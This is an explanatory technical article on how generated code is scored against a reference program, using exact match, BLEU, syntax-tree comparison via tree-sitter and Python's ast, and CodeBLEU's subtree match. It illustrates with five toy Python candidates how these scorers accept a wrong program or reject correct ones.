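# Comparing generated code with a reference program by syntax tree and data flow

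## What it means for generated code to match a reference

Reference-based scoring grades a program written by a language model by comparing it with another program that someone already trusts. The idea came from machine translation, where researchers score a system's output against a human translation. For code, a prompt describes the task in plain language or as unfinished code with a gap to fill. The program the model generates is the candidate. The reference is a program taken as a correct answer; *MATCH* (2025), which proposes its own scorer, describes it as a solution known to solve the task. The scorer compares the two and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1.

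The scorer should measure functional correctness, meaning whether the program does what the prompt asked. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the ideal scorer as a function that takes the problem description, the generated code and, optionally, a reference, a set of tests, or both. It returns 1 if the code is correct and 0 otherwise. If there are tests, a scorer can run the code. If there is only a reference, it has to compare the two programs without running either. If there is neither, a person or another language model has to read the code and judge it.

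### A reference function and five candidates

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the reference is this piece of Python:

```python
def f(x, y):
    s = x + y
    return s
```

Here are five candidates that a model might plausibly produce. The comment lines are labels and do not belong to the programs.

```python
# renamed
def g(a, b):
    t = a + b
    return t

# parentheses
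def f(x, y):
    s = (x + y)
    return s

# minus
def f(x, y):
    s = x - y
    return s

# extra-line
def f(x, y):
    n = 0
    s = x + y
    return s

# inlined
def f(x, y):
    return x + y
```

All the versions are correct except minus, which returns -1 for the inputs 2 and 3 where the reference returns 5. The parentheses change nothing, because Python computes the whole sum before storing it. The extra line creates a variable that the function never uses. The inlined version returns the sum directly instead of storing it first. The renamed version does the same computation, but a test has to call it as `g` instead of `f`.

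"Correct" here means equivalent to the reference. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines two programs as equivalent if they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs. The benchmark asks language models to tell equivalent pairs of programs from inequivalent ones. Some of the equivalent pairs come from renaming variables, and others from deleting dead code, which is code with no effect on the result. The renamed and extra-line candidates are small examples of the same two changes.

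### Exact match and token overlap

The strictest comparison is exact match, which gives 1 if the candidate and reference are the same text, usually after tidying whitespace, and 0 otherwise. All five candidates get 0. That is the right score for minus, but the other four are false rejections, meaning correct code with a low score. A false acceptance is wrong code with a high score. Exact match never produces one as long as the reference is right, because identical programs behave the same way.

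Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, considered exact match too strict for this reason. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026) still used it in *Green AI*, where they measured the accuracy and energy use of 25 models at code completion. For one task, predicting the next line of a file in a real repository, they combined exact match with edit similarity, which is higher when fewer single-character changes separate two strings. They acknowledge that correct code can use other names, but they expect the model to follow the project's naming because it is given the project's other files. They add that a near miss can still save a developer some typing. This defence is reasonable for one line inside an existing file, but much weaker for a free-standing function like `f`, where nothing in the prompt indicates that the sum should be called `s`.

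A looser approach gives partial credit for shared tokens, the names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks that make up a program's text. BLEU, a score introduced for machine translation in 2002, compares runs of one to four tokens. For each length, it computes the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference. The counts are clipped, so a run can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, and a candidate gains nothing by repeating a common token. BLEU then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

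The parentheses candidate shows clipping at work. It contains two opening and two closing parentheses, the reference contains one of each, and so only 15 of the candidate's 17 tokens count as matched. For minus the four shares are 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 8/12, and the fourth root of their product is 0.80. The same arithmetic gives these scores for all five, leaving out line breaks and indentation:

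| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| parentheses | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| minus | no | 0 | 0.80 |
| extra-line | yes | 0 | 0.72 |
| inlined | yes | 0 | 0.58 |

The only wrong program scores highest because it differs from the reference by a single token, while each correct candidate differs by more. The renamed version shares 8 of its 15 tokens with the reference but no sequence of three, so one of the factors in its score is zero, which makes the whole score zero. (Many implementations add a small constant to avoid this, called smoothing, and would give it a low score instead.) Any threshold that accepts a correct candidate also accepts the wrong one. Five toy programs prove little about real output, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, also found that wrong programs often had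 higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

### Comparing structure

A structural scorer compares what the text stands for in the grammar of the language. It begins by turning each program into a syntax tree, a tree whose nodes are the grammatical parts of the program; many scorers leave this step to a tool called tree-sitter. Written as an indented outline, the tree of the reference function looks roughly like this:

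```text
function f
    parameters
        x
        y
    body
        assignment
            s
            sum
                x
                y
        return
            s
```

Renaming changes only the labels at the tips of this tree, not its shape. A scorer that ignores those labels can therefore give full marks to the renamed candidate, which exact match and BLEU scored zero. The extra-line candidate has one more assignment in its body. The inlined candidate lacks the assignment and has the sum under the return instead. Whether the parentheses add a node depends on the tool that builds the tree.

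Comparing syntax trees without variable names can miss differences in what the code computes. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CSSG*, give the example of two snippets that both set `x = 1` and `y = x + 1`. The first then sets `z = x + 1`, while the second sets `z = y + 1`. Without the names, the two trees are identical, but `z` is 2 in the first snippet and 3 in the second.

For this reason, some scorers also record how variables depend on one another. In the reference function, `s` gets its value from `x` and `y`, and the function returns `s`. The renamed candidate has the same relations under other names. The extra-line candidate adds a variable `n` that depends on nothing. The inlined candidate has no `s`, so it has neither relation. Ren and colleagues' CodeBLEU adds syntax-tree and data-flow comparisons to BLEU.

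This approach also has trouble with Minus, whose syntax tree has the same shape as the reference's but contains a subtraction in place of the addition. In both programs, `s` depends on `x` and `y`. A record of which variables feed into `s` doesn't show the error, because the error is in how the program combines them.

### Running the code

Tests avoid all of this because they don't compare the text. A test calls the function with chosen inputs and checks the result. Calling it with 2 and 3 is enough to distinguish the minus version from the other four.

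In 2021, when most researchers still scored generated code by matching it against a reference, Chen and colleagues argued for testing it instead. Their main objection to matching was that a large and complicated set of programs can do the same thing as the reference, and a matching score cannot account for them. They also pointed out that programmers judge code by whether it passes tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Because generated code is often wrong and may do damage when it runs, they also had to build a sandbox, which isolates a program from the host machine and the network.

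Tests are the better measure where they exist, but they can also accept wrong code or reject correct code. A suite that only used 0 as the second argument would accept minus in place of plus, because `x - 0` and `x + 0` are equal. Thin coverage was a concern with HumanEval, and a later version, HumanEval-plus, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, according to Yang and colleagues. Tests can reject correct code when they check details the task never mentioned. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software projects and the projects' own tests decide the result. The audit covered 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about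 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. The faults included overly strict tests and tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

These audits weaken the case for treating a test result as the truth, but they do little to support reference matching, because over-strict tests and matching scores both penalise a correct program for differing from the one the test or reference writer had in mind.

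### When there is nothing to run

Generated code often cannot be tested by running it. Lu and colleagues mention code that a model has only partly written and fragments that will not compile on their own. A single line from the middle of a function cannot be tested until someone supplies the rest.

Missing dependencies are another obstacle to running tests. To test the next-line task, Alizadeh and colleagues would have had to resolve each repository's dependencies and build complete software systems, which would have severely limited the scale of the study. They therefore used text similarity for those 2,100 problems, and ran tests in a ready-made container for a second set of small, self-contained problems.

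Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, consider a company that wants to evaluate models on its own repositories. Some past changes have no tests, or have tests that don't cover them, and someone has to build and maintain a working environment for each repository. The change that the developers actually made can serve as a reference for each task, and comparing a candidate with it takes little computation. Gerek and colleagues reject reference similarity, however, because it fails valid solutions that look different. They have one model write a checklist of requirements for the task and another mark the candidate against it. This removes the dependence on a single solution, but the score now depends on the judgement of two models. A fixed comparison of two programs gives the same score every time, and anyone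 can trace how it was calculated.

### Why every static comparison makes mistakes

A static comparison examines programs without running them. No static comparison can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Rice (1953) proved a general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, a question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Whether a program is equivalent to a given reference is a question about what it computes, and the answer differs between programs.

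No program can decide for every candidate whether it is equivalent to the reference, even when the reference is a function `f` that only returns `x + y`. For any program A, we can write a candidate that runs A, discards its output, and then returns `x + y`. This candidate agrees with `f` on every input if A stops, and never returns if A runs forever. A procedure that could always decide whether a candidate is equivalent to `f` could therefore decide whether A stops, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve that for every A. Looking for a counterexample instead does not avoid the difficulty. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) contains a proof that no program can find, for every pair of inequivalent programs, an input on which they differ.

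Equivalence can still be proved for some particular pairs of programs. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five language models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages and asked for proofs of equivalence that software could check. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first, and 80% once the models could revise them using its feedback. A failed proof doesn't show that two programs differ, so a method like this must sometimes return no verdict.

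A scorer that always returns a verdict must be wrong about some pairs of programs, and its design determines whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects them. Exact match makes only false rejections. Ignoring names, brackets or unused lines removes some of these errors, but any of the ignored parts can contain a real mistake that the scorer then misses, as happened with the two snippets that computed `z`. The impossibility result does not make the errors on the five candidates unavoidable, since a programmer can judge all five at a glance. A structural scorer gets such cases wrong because it counts shared parts without working out what the program computes.

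## How tree-sitter turns code into a syntax tree

Many structural scorers get their syntax trees from tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool built with text editors in mind. Tree-sitter's *Introduction* lists aims that include parsing any programming language, re-parsing a file on every keystroke, and giving useful results despite syntax errors, which a half-typed file usually contains. The first and third aims also suit scoring, because a benchmark may cover several languages and models sometimes write code that does not parse.

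Tree-sitter needs a grammar for each language it parses, including Python. Someone writes the grammar, and tree-sitter generates a parser from it. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (Bieber, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that tree-sitter supports over 40 languages.

### From a grammar file to a parser

A grammar is a list of rules, each describing how to build one kind of syntax node from smaller pieces. The rules go in a JavaScript file named `grammar.js`. A much simplified grammar for the line `s = x + y` could contain these four:

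```javascript
assignment: $ => seq(
  field('left', $.identifier), '=', field('right', $._expression)),

_expression: $ => choice($.identifier, $.binary_operator),

binary_operator: $ => prec.left(seq(
  field('left', $._expression), choice('+', '-'), field('right', $._expression))),

identifier: $ => /[a-z]+/
```

Here `seq` means one piece after another, `choice` means any one of the pieces, and `$.` refers to another rule. A quoted string matches that exact text. The pattern in the last rule matches any run of lower-case letters. `field` labels a child with its role, such as `left`. The underscore in `_expression` keeps that rule out of the finished tree, where it would only add a node around a single child. `prec.left` makes `x - y - z` mean `(x - y) - z`.

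The command `tree-sitter generate` turns this file into a parser written in C, `parser.c`. According to Tree-sitter's notes for contributors, the command first evaluates the JavaScript and converts the rules to JSON. It then splits them into a lexical grammar, which describes how characters form tokens, and a syntax grammar, which describes how tokens and smaller nodes form larger ones. A scorer then needs only the compiled parser and tree-sitter's C library, which it can call from Python and many other languages.

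Tree-sitter makes most of its decisions about how to read a program during this generation step. It builds on LR parsing, which Donald Knuth invented in 1965. Lezer's *System Guide*, the manual for another LR-based parser generator, describes the method briefly. The generator works through the grammar and records every state the parser can be in. For each state, it makes a table of the action to take for each possible next token. If every entry holds a single action, the parser never has to choose between actions.

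An entry with two possible actions is a conflict, and `tree-sitter generate` stops with an error message when it finds one. Tree-sitter's *Writing the Grammar* gives the example `-a * b`, where the minus sign could apply to `a` or to the whole product. The grammar's author resolves the conflict by giving one rule higher precedence.

### Splitting the text into tokens

Tree-sitter finds tokens as it parses, rather than splitting the whole file into tokens first. At each position, the lexer (the part that finds tokens) tries only the tokens that the grammar allows there. If several match, it chooses the one with the highest precedence. It breaks ties by choosing the longest match, then a fixed string over a pattern, then the token that comes first in the grammar. The word `return` in the reference function matches both the fixed string `return` and the pattern for identifiers. Both matches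 are six characters long, so the lexer chooses the fixed string. A variable named `returned` would be an identifier because the identifier match is longer.

The lexer can let invalid code through because it looks only for tokens allowed at the current position. The documentation gives the example of `a instanceofSomething`, which is invalid JavaScript. An identifier cannot directly follow `a`, so the lexer looks for an operator, finds `instanceof` at the start of the next word, and reads `Something` as a separate token. The parser then accepts the expression. Declaring the identifier as the grammar's word token prevents this, because the lexer then reads the whole word before checking for a keyword.

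Python's blocks depend on indentation, and a pattern for a single token cannot compare one line's indentation with an earlier line's. The Python grammar therefore also uses an external scanner, hand-written C code that tracks indentation and produces special tokens where a block begins and ends. In the reference function, one of these tokens comes before `s = x + y` and another after `return s`, and the parser treats everything between them as the function's body.

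### Building the tree

The parser keeps a stack of the pieces it has read but not yet combined. On the second line of the reference function, it reads `s`, `=`, `x`, `+` and `y`. The next token marks the end of the line, so nothing can extend the sum. Following the table entry for this situation, the parser replaces `x`, `+` and `y` on the stack with one `binary_operator` node that has them as its children. It then combines `s`, `=` and the new node into an `assignment`. The tree grows from the leaves upwards until a single node covers the whole file. If the next token had been `*`, the parser would have read on before combining anything, because multiplication takes precedence over addition.

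Some ambiguities need more than one token of lookahead. In JavaScript, `[x, y]` can be a list of two values or a pattern that unpacks a list into two variables, as in `[x, y] = arr`. Only the text after the closing bracket shows which it is. The grammar's author can declare the two rules as an intended conflict, and the parser then follows both readings at once. This extension of LR parsing is called generalised LR (GLR) parsing. Usually one reading fails when a later token does not fit it. If both succeed, tree-sitter keeps the one with the higher dynamic precedence, a number the author can attach to a rule, so a scorer still receives only one tree.

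### Named nodes and the S-expression

A concrete syntax tree has a node for every token, including commas and parentheses. An abstract syntax tree leaves out the details that matter less for analysis. Tree-sitter builds concrete trees, but *Basic Parsing* explains that programs can read them as roughly abstract by skipping the anonymous nodes. A node is named if it comes from a rule with its own name, and anonymous if the grammar contains it only as a quoted string. In a language where a condition stands in parentheses, an `if` statement has five children: the condition and the body, which are named, and the tokens `if`, `(` and `)`, which are anonymous.

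The tree of the reference function has 23 nodes, of which 15 are named. The anonymous ones are `def`, the two parentheses, the comma, the colon, `=`, `+` and `return`.

Tree-sitter can print a tree as an S-expression, in which each node is a pair of parentheses around its type and its children. Where a child has a field, the field's name stands in front of it. These are the S-expressions of the reference function and the minus candidate, with line breaks added:

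```text
reference:
(module
  (function_definition
    name: (identifier)
    parameters: (parameters (identifier) (identifier))
    body: (block
      (expression_statement
        (assignment
          left: (identifier)
          right: (binary_operator left: (identifier) right: (identifier))))
      (return_statement (identifier)))))

minus:
(module
  (function_definition
    name: (identifier)
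    parameters: (parameters (identifier) (identifier))
    body: (block
      (expression_statement
        (assignment
          left: (identifier)
          right: (binary_operator left: (identifier) right: (identifier))))
      (return_statement (identifier)))))
```

The two S-expressions are identical. The default S-expression shows only named nodes, as Tree-sitter's chapter on writing tests confirms, and `+` and `-` are anonymous. The manual's tree for a small Go function that returns `a + 1` also shows the two operands without the plus sign. Any scorer that compares this text will give the minus candidate full marks. CodeBLEU's syntax score counts the subtrees shared between S-expressions of this kind.

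The renamed candidate also has the same S-expression as the reference, because the S-expression includes each `identifier` node but omits the name. The parentheses candidate has a different S-expression because it has an added `parenthesized_expression` node around the sum. The S-expressions of the extra-line and inlined candidates also differ from the reference's.

The full tree contains everything the printed version leaves out. The plus or minus sign has its own anonymous node, and every node records where it starts and ends in the source, so a program can look up the names. A scorer can also search for particular operators. For example, Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax* includes a pattern that finds every `!=` comparison with null. A scorer that misses the difference between plus and minus does so because its designer chose the default printout. It could detect the difference by visiting the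 anonymous nodes too.

### Python's own syntax tree

Python comes with a module, `ast`, that gives programs access to Python's own abstract syntax tree. In outline, its tree for `x + y` looks like this:

```text
BinOp
    left: Name x, Load()
    op: Add()
    right: Name y, Load()
```

In this tree, the operator is the node `Add()`, and the minus candidate has `Sub()` in the same place. The tree also contains the names, with `Load()` for a variable that the code reads and `Store()` for one that receives a value. The grammar in Python's *ast* documentation has no node for parentheses, which only affect how the other nodes nest. For example, `(x + y) * 2` and `x + y * 2` have different trees, but `(x + y)` and `x + y` have the same one.

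Version 3.14 added to the module a function, `ast.compare`, that checks whether two trees are equal and by default ignores line numbers and other positions. The table compares the trees of the reference and the five candidates. The `ast` counts include the `Load()` and `Store()` nodes.

| Program | Tree-sitter, named nodes | Tree-sitter, all nodes | `ast` nodes | Same S-expression as reference? | Equal under `ast.compare`? |
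|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 15 | 23 | 17 | – | – |
| renamed | 15 | 23 | 17 | yes | no |
| parentheses | 16 | 26 | 17 | no | yes |
| minus | 15 | 23 | 17 | yes | no |
| extra-line | 19 | 28 | 21 | no | no |
| inlined | 11 | 18 | 12 | no | no |

Testing the S-expressions for equality accepts one correct program and the wrong one. `ast.compare` is slightly more lenient than exact match. It accepts only the parentheses candidate, so it avoids accepting the wrong program but rejects three of the four correct ones.

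Python's built-in syntax tree module can only parse Python, which limits its use in benchmarks that cover several languages. The `python_graphs` library by Bieber and colleagues analyzes only Python, so it can work directly on the built-in trees. It builds graphs of how programs execute and how their variables depend on one another.

### Code that does not parse

The two parsers differ most on broken code. Suppose a model leaves out the closing bracket of the parentheses candidate:

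```python
def f(x, y):
    s = (x + y
    return s
```

Python's parser raises a `SyntaxError` and returns no tree. This is reasonable because the parser's main job is to prepare code for running, and Python cannot run any part of this file. Some other Python parsers can recover from errors, including Parso, which the `ast` documentation mentions.

Tree-sitter returns a tree for the whole text even when the text contains syntax errors, and it marks each error in one of two ways. It puts text that it does not recognise in an `ERROR` node. If a token seems to be missing, such as a closing parenthesis, the parser may insert it and continue. The inserted token appears in the tree as `MISSING` and has no width, because no text corresponds to it. Tree-sitter assigns a penalty to errors and keeps an insertion only if the resulting tree has the lowest penalty. During error recovery, it first calls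 the external scanner with every token marked as allowed, so the scanner's author has to write code that handles this case.

Syntax errors damage the tree to different degrees. A `MISSING` parenthesis leaves the function almost intact, while an `ERROR` node high in the tree can take the place of the function definition itself. The blog post *Is tree-sitter good enough?* describes a developer's experiments with broken code. Tree-sitter handled many of the examples surprisingly well, but the developer concluded that anyone who wants good results on one language's typical mistakes should expect to spend a lot of time on adjustments.

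This difference matters for scoring because many model outputs have syntax errors, such as unbalanced brackets or a line cut off at the length limit. A scorer built on Python's parser has no tree to compare for these outputs. It can give the candidate zero, leave it out, or compare text instead.

Leaving candidates out changes what an average similarity score measures. In *From Interface to Inference*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether masked diffusion models, which can fill in a program's tokens in any order, produce programs that resemble those they write strictly from left to right. They parsed the programs with `ast` and measured the similarity of the trees, once with only the pairs in which both programs parsed and once with only the pairs in which both passed the tests. For the left-to-right and random orders, they drew 32 samples per problem, partly to make up for the lower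 share of valid programs. These filters are justified for a question about the structure of working programs. If the aim were to rank models by quality, the first filter would favour a model that often wrote code that didn't parse, because the average would exclude those failures.

With tree-sitter, a scorer can compare every candidate and give partial credit to code that is one bracket short. This credit is useful for code that a person will finish and for fragments that cannot run on their own. It is misleading as a measure of functional correctness, since the function above fails every test. To treat such code separately, a scorer has to check for both `ERROR` and `MISSING` nodes, because a search for the first does not find the second. The command `tree-sitter parse` exits with a failure status if a file has any parse errors.

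Parsing without errors is weak evidence that code is valid. Python's `ast.parse` accepts the single line `return 42`, but the compiler rejects it because the `return` is outside a function. Tree-sitter can be even more lenient, as the `instanceofSomething` example showed.

### How the choice of parser changes the tree

Even valid code has no single correct syntax tree. In the reference function, the `x` in the sum is seven levels deep in tree-sitter's tree and five levels deep in Python's, counting the root as the first level. The relative size of two trees also depends on the parser and on which nodes are counted. The inlined candidate has 73% as many named nodes as the reference, 78% as many nodes of all kinds, and 71% as many `ast` nodes. These differences affect any score that divides by the number of nodes.

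*Evaluating the Impact of Source Code Parsers on ML4SE Models* (2022) examined how the choice of parser affects models used in machine learning for software engineering (ML4SE). The study compared the trees from several parsers by size, depth, branching factor (how many children a node has), and number of distinct node types and tokens. The trees differed between parsers. The researchers then trained two models on the trees to predict method names, and scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that were right with the share of right words that the model predicted.

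The choice of parser affected the quality of both models. This effect held up in a bootstrap analysis, which resamples the test data many times to see whether a difference persists. Shallower trees generally gave better results, but the parsers ranked differently for the two models, so the study does not identify one best parser. According to the study, papers on this task treat F1 differences of less than 2 percentage points as significant, so a difference between two models trained on trees from different parsers could come partly from the parsers. The study tested trained models. A fixed scoring formula may react differently, but it also takes the tree as input.

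Much of the variation in depth comes from how a grammar handles expressions. JavaScript's official specification encodes the order of operations in a chain of nested rules. If a tree-sitter grammar copied these rules, the statement `return x + y;` would have twenty levels of nesting, with nodes for bitwise and conditional operations that the code does not contain. Tree-sitter's guide recommends a flat rule for all binary operators, with precedence numbers that set the order of operations. A smaller decision is whether the general category "expression" gets a visible node. If it did in Python, the reference function would have four more named nodes, one each around the sum, its two operands and the returned `s`, raising its count from 15 to 19.

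Whoever writes a grammar also chooses the names of its node types. In the tree-sitter manual's tutorial, which uses a simplified Go grammar, a function is a `function_definition` and the type `int` is a `primitive_type`. The tree in the manual's chapter on syntax highlighting labels them `function_declaration` and `type_identifier`, and places the returned value inside an additional `expression_list` node.

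New versions of a grammar can bring the same kind of changes. Under tree-sitter's publishing guide, grammar authors should raise the major version number when they incompatibly change node types or structure, and the minor number when they add node types. They have more freedom while the version begins with 0, but should be cautious if the grammar already has users. A scorer that installs the latest grammar each time can therefore produce different trees from the same two programs, and CodeBLEU scores have changed between software versions.

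Python's trees may change with each release of the language. Version 3.9 removed the `Index` node that used to surround the zero in `a[0]`. Before version 3.8, the number `0` was a `Num` node and the text `"0"` was a `Str` node; since then, both have been `Constant` nodes.

Some of these changes don't affect the comparison, because a scorer parses the candidate and the reference with the same tool. If a new version only renames a node type, the name changes in both trees. But merging two types can hide a mistake. Python used to give `"0"` and `0` different node types and now gives them the same one, so a scorer that compares only node types can no longer detect that a candidate returns `"0"` where the reference returns `0`.

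## How CodeBLEU compares subtrees

CodeBLEU combines four scores. Ren and colleagues call the one that compares syntax trees the syntactic AST match, where AST stands for abstract syntax tree. It breaks both trees into subtrees, each consisting of a node and everything below it, and divides one count by another:

```text
                 candidate subtrees that match the reference (clipped)
subtree score =  -----------------------------------------------------
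                             all subtrees of the reference
```

As in BLEU, clipping means that each part of the candidate can match only once. A candidate that contains every subtree of the reference gets 1, and one that contains none of them gets 0.

Ren and colleagues give a small Java example in which the candidate differs from the reference in four places. The candidate converts its result to `float` instead of `int`, names a variable `c` instead of `d`, and lacks a closing brace. A constant is also `0` in one program and `0.0` in the other. The candidate contains 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees, so the score is 13/21, or 61.9%. In their second example, only the names of local variables differ, and the score is 100%. Variable names therefore don't affect the score, so the other three differences must account for all eight missing subtrees in the first example.

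### What the released code does

Microsoft released the code for CodeBLEU as part of CodeXGLUE, its collection of benchmarks for models that work with code. Shortened and with simpler names, the part that computes the subtree score works like this:

```python
def subtrees(root):
    found = []
    stack = [root]
    while stack:
        node = stack.pop()
        found.append(node.sexp())
        for child in node.children:
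            if child.children:
                stack.append(child)
    return found

cand = subtrees(parse(candidate))
ref = subtrees(parse(reference))
matches = 0
for tree in ref:
    if tree in cand:
        matches += 1
score = matches / len(ref)
```

The function `subtrees` puts the root of a tree-sitter tree on a stack. Until the stack is empty, it takes a node off, writes it out as an S-expression, and adds every child that has children of its own. The result is a list with one S-expression for each node that has children. A leaf, such as a variable name, has no entry of its own, but its type appears in the entries of the nodes above it.

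The reference function has eight nodes with children. These are the four smallest entries in its list:

```text
(parameters (identifier) (identifier))
(return_statement (identifier))
(binary_operator left: (identifier) right: (identifier))
(assignment left: (identifier)
  right: (binary_operator left: (identifier) right: (identifier)))
```

The other four belong to the expression statement around the assignment, the function's body block, the function definition and the module. Each entry contains the text of everything below its node, so the module's entry is the S-expression of the whole file.

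Finally, the program counts the entries in the reference's list that also occur in the candidate's list. Two entries match only if their text is identical. Microsoft's version records the depth of each node but doesn't use it in the comparison, so a subtree can match at any level of the other tree.

### Leaves: removed or only stripped of their text?

Ren and colleagues write that they leave out all the leaves of the tree because these hold the names of functions and variables, which they consider unimportant. But the released code drops only the text of each leaf, because an S-expression doesn't include it, and keeps the leaf's type and its place in the tree.

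Suppose a candidate ends with `return 0` where the reference has `return s`. In the released code, `(return_statement (integer))` doesn't match `(return_statement (identifier))`, so the return statement and the subtrees that contain it (the block, the function definition and the module) all fail to match, and the candidate gets 4/8. If the leaves were actually removed, both statements would be `(return_statement)`, and the candidate would get 8/8 even though it returns the wrong value. Adding a third parameter to the function's header wouldn't change the score either.

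The Java example fits the released code better than the description. Ren and colleagues attribute the lost points to the candidate's data type errors, including the difference between `0` and `0.0`. A constant is a leaf, so a scorer that removed the leaves could not detect that error. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of how to assess code generation models, describes the rule as disregarding the values in the leaves, as the released code does. However, the study used its own implementation of CodeBLEU, so its scores may differ from Microsoft's in other respects.

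### The subtree scores of the five candidates

The table shows which of the reference's eight subtrees the released code finds in each candidate, using the tree-sitter trees from the previous section.

| Reference subtree | renamed | parentheses | minus | extra-line | inlined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| module | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| function definition | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| parameters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
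| block | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| expression statement | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| assignment | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| sum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| return statement | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Matches** | 8/8 | 3/8 | 8/8 | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| **Score** | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The subtree score handles the renamed candidate best, raising it from 0.00 under BLEU to full marks. Minus also gets full marks, up from 0.80, because its S-expression is identical to the reference's. Any threshold that rejects minus would therefore reject every program, including an exact copy of the reference. The other three candidates are correct, but two of them score much lower than under BLEU. The parentheses version falls from 0.67 to 0.38 and the inlined version from 0.58 to 0.25.

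The reference's eight subtrees all differ from one another, so clipping would not change any of these scores. Removing the leaves would not change them either.

### How one change spreads up the tree

The parentheses candidate differs from the reference by one added node, yet five of the eight subtrees don't match. The new node, `parenthesized_expression`, sits between the assignment and the sum. The sum is unchanged and still matches, but the assignment doesn't, because its text now contains `parenthesized_expression`. The expression statement, block, function definition and module all contain the assignment, so they don't match either.

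In general, a structural change makes every subtree that contains it fail to match. If the reference has n subtrees, all different, and p of them contain the change, the score is 1 − p/n. p depends on how deep in the tree the change is, not on its effect on the program's behaviour. Adding a second function after `f` changes only the module, so the score is 7/8. Adding a line to the body also changes the block and the function definition, so the score is 5/8. Replacing `y` with `2` in the sum changes the sum and the five nodes above it, so the score is 2/8. That last candidate is wrong, but the correct inlined version gets the same score. A tree edit distance would instead count each inserted, deleted or relabelled node once, so the parentheses would count as one insertion.

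A harmful addition lowers the score no more than a harmless one in the same place. If the extra line were `return 0` instead of `n = 0`, the function would always return 0, and its score would still be 5/8.

The score also depends on the size of the program. A function with twenty lines of the form `s = x + y` followed by a return statement has 65 subtrees, three for each of the twenty lines and five for the rest. Adding parentheses to one of the sums changes five of them, so the score is 60/65, or 0.92, by the formula as Ren and colleagues wrote it. The same harmless change to the short reference function gives 0.38. Correct code is therefore most likely to score low when it is a short function or has deep nesting, where each surrounding loop or condition adds nodes above the change.

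Two studies of how well models cope with reworded prompts show the same pattern in real benchmark code. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) took partial programs from HumanEval and MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems, and changed their syntax and formatting in ways meant to preserve their meaning. It scored each altered program against the original with the CodeXGLUE code. The syntax score was above 0.9 for 77% of the transformations, and the data-flow score, the part of CodeBLEU that compares variable dependencies, was above 0.9 for 89%. The relatively low scores came from inserting dead code, replacing `for` loops with `while` loops, and turning docstrings (descriptions written as strings inside a function) into comments. The first two add conditions, loops or variables, which lower the score as the extra line does.

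*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) also found comparatively low CodeBLEU scores for inserted dead code in Java, JavaScript and C++. The scores cover all of CodeBLEU, so the syntax part is only one possible cause. Human annotators rated the semantic similarity of the altered prompts to the originals between 0.94 and 0.96.

Both studies treat high scores as a sign that a transformation kept the code's meaning. A high subtree score is weak evidence of that, because a transformation that replaced every plus sign with a minus sign would have scored 1.

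### Changes that cost nothing

The subtree score does not depend on anything the S-expression leaves out, which in Python means names, operators and the values of numbers. An older version of the Python grammar, whose node types are listed on Hackage (Haskell's package archive), has one type for binary operators such as plus and minus, one for comparisons, and one for `and` and `or`. Swapping two operators within one of these groups leaves the S-expression unchanged.

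Many ordinary bugs are changes of this kind. Each of these pairs gets full marks if the rest of the program matches:

| Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|
| `i < n` | `i <= n` |
| `a and b` | `a or b` |
| `range(10)` | `range(9)` |
| `min(x, y)` | `max(x, y)` |
| `return total / n` | `return n / total` |

Changing a literal's type lowers the score, since `0` is an `integer` node and `0.0` is a `float` node. Swapping `True` and `False` also lowers it because the Python grammar gives them separate node types, but swapping `0` and `1` doesn't, since both are `integer` nodes.

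Reordering statements can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose the reference computes `t = a * b` and then `u = t + c`. Both lines have the same S-expression, so swapping them doesn't change the score. The swapped program fails when it runs, because it uses `t` before giving it a value.

The documentation of an unofficial `codebleu` package, which implements Ren and colleagues' measure, has an example of differences that the subtree comparison doesn't detect. The reference is a function `sum` that returns `second + first`, and the candidate is a function `add` that returns `a + b`. The syntax score is 1.0, although the names differ and the operands are in the opposite order. That score is appropriate here because addition gives the same result in either order. If both functions subtracted instead, the syntax score would still be 1.0, but the candidate's result would have the wrong sign.

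Ren and colleagues knew about part of this problem. In their example, a Java function should return the mean of an array, but the candidate computes the mean and then returns the sum. The programs differ only by one variable name in the last line, and the subtree score is 100. Ren and colleagues added the data-flow part of CodeBLEU to catch errors like this one.

### A recall score, and what it does with extra code

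The denominator counts only the reference's subtrees, so the score is a recall, the share of those subtrees that the scorer finds in the candidate. A precision would divide by the number of subtrees in the candidate, so it would fall whenever the model added unrelated code.

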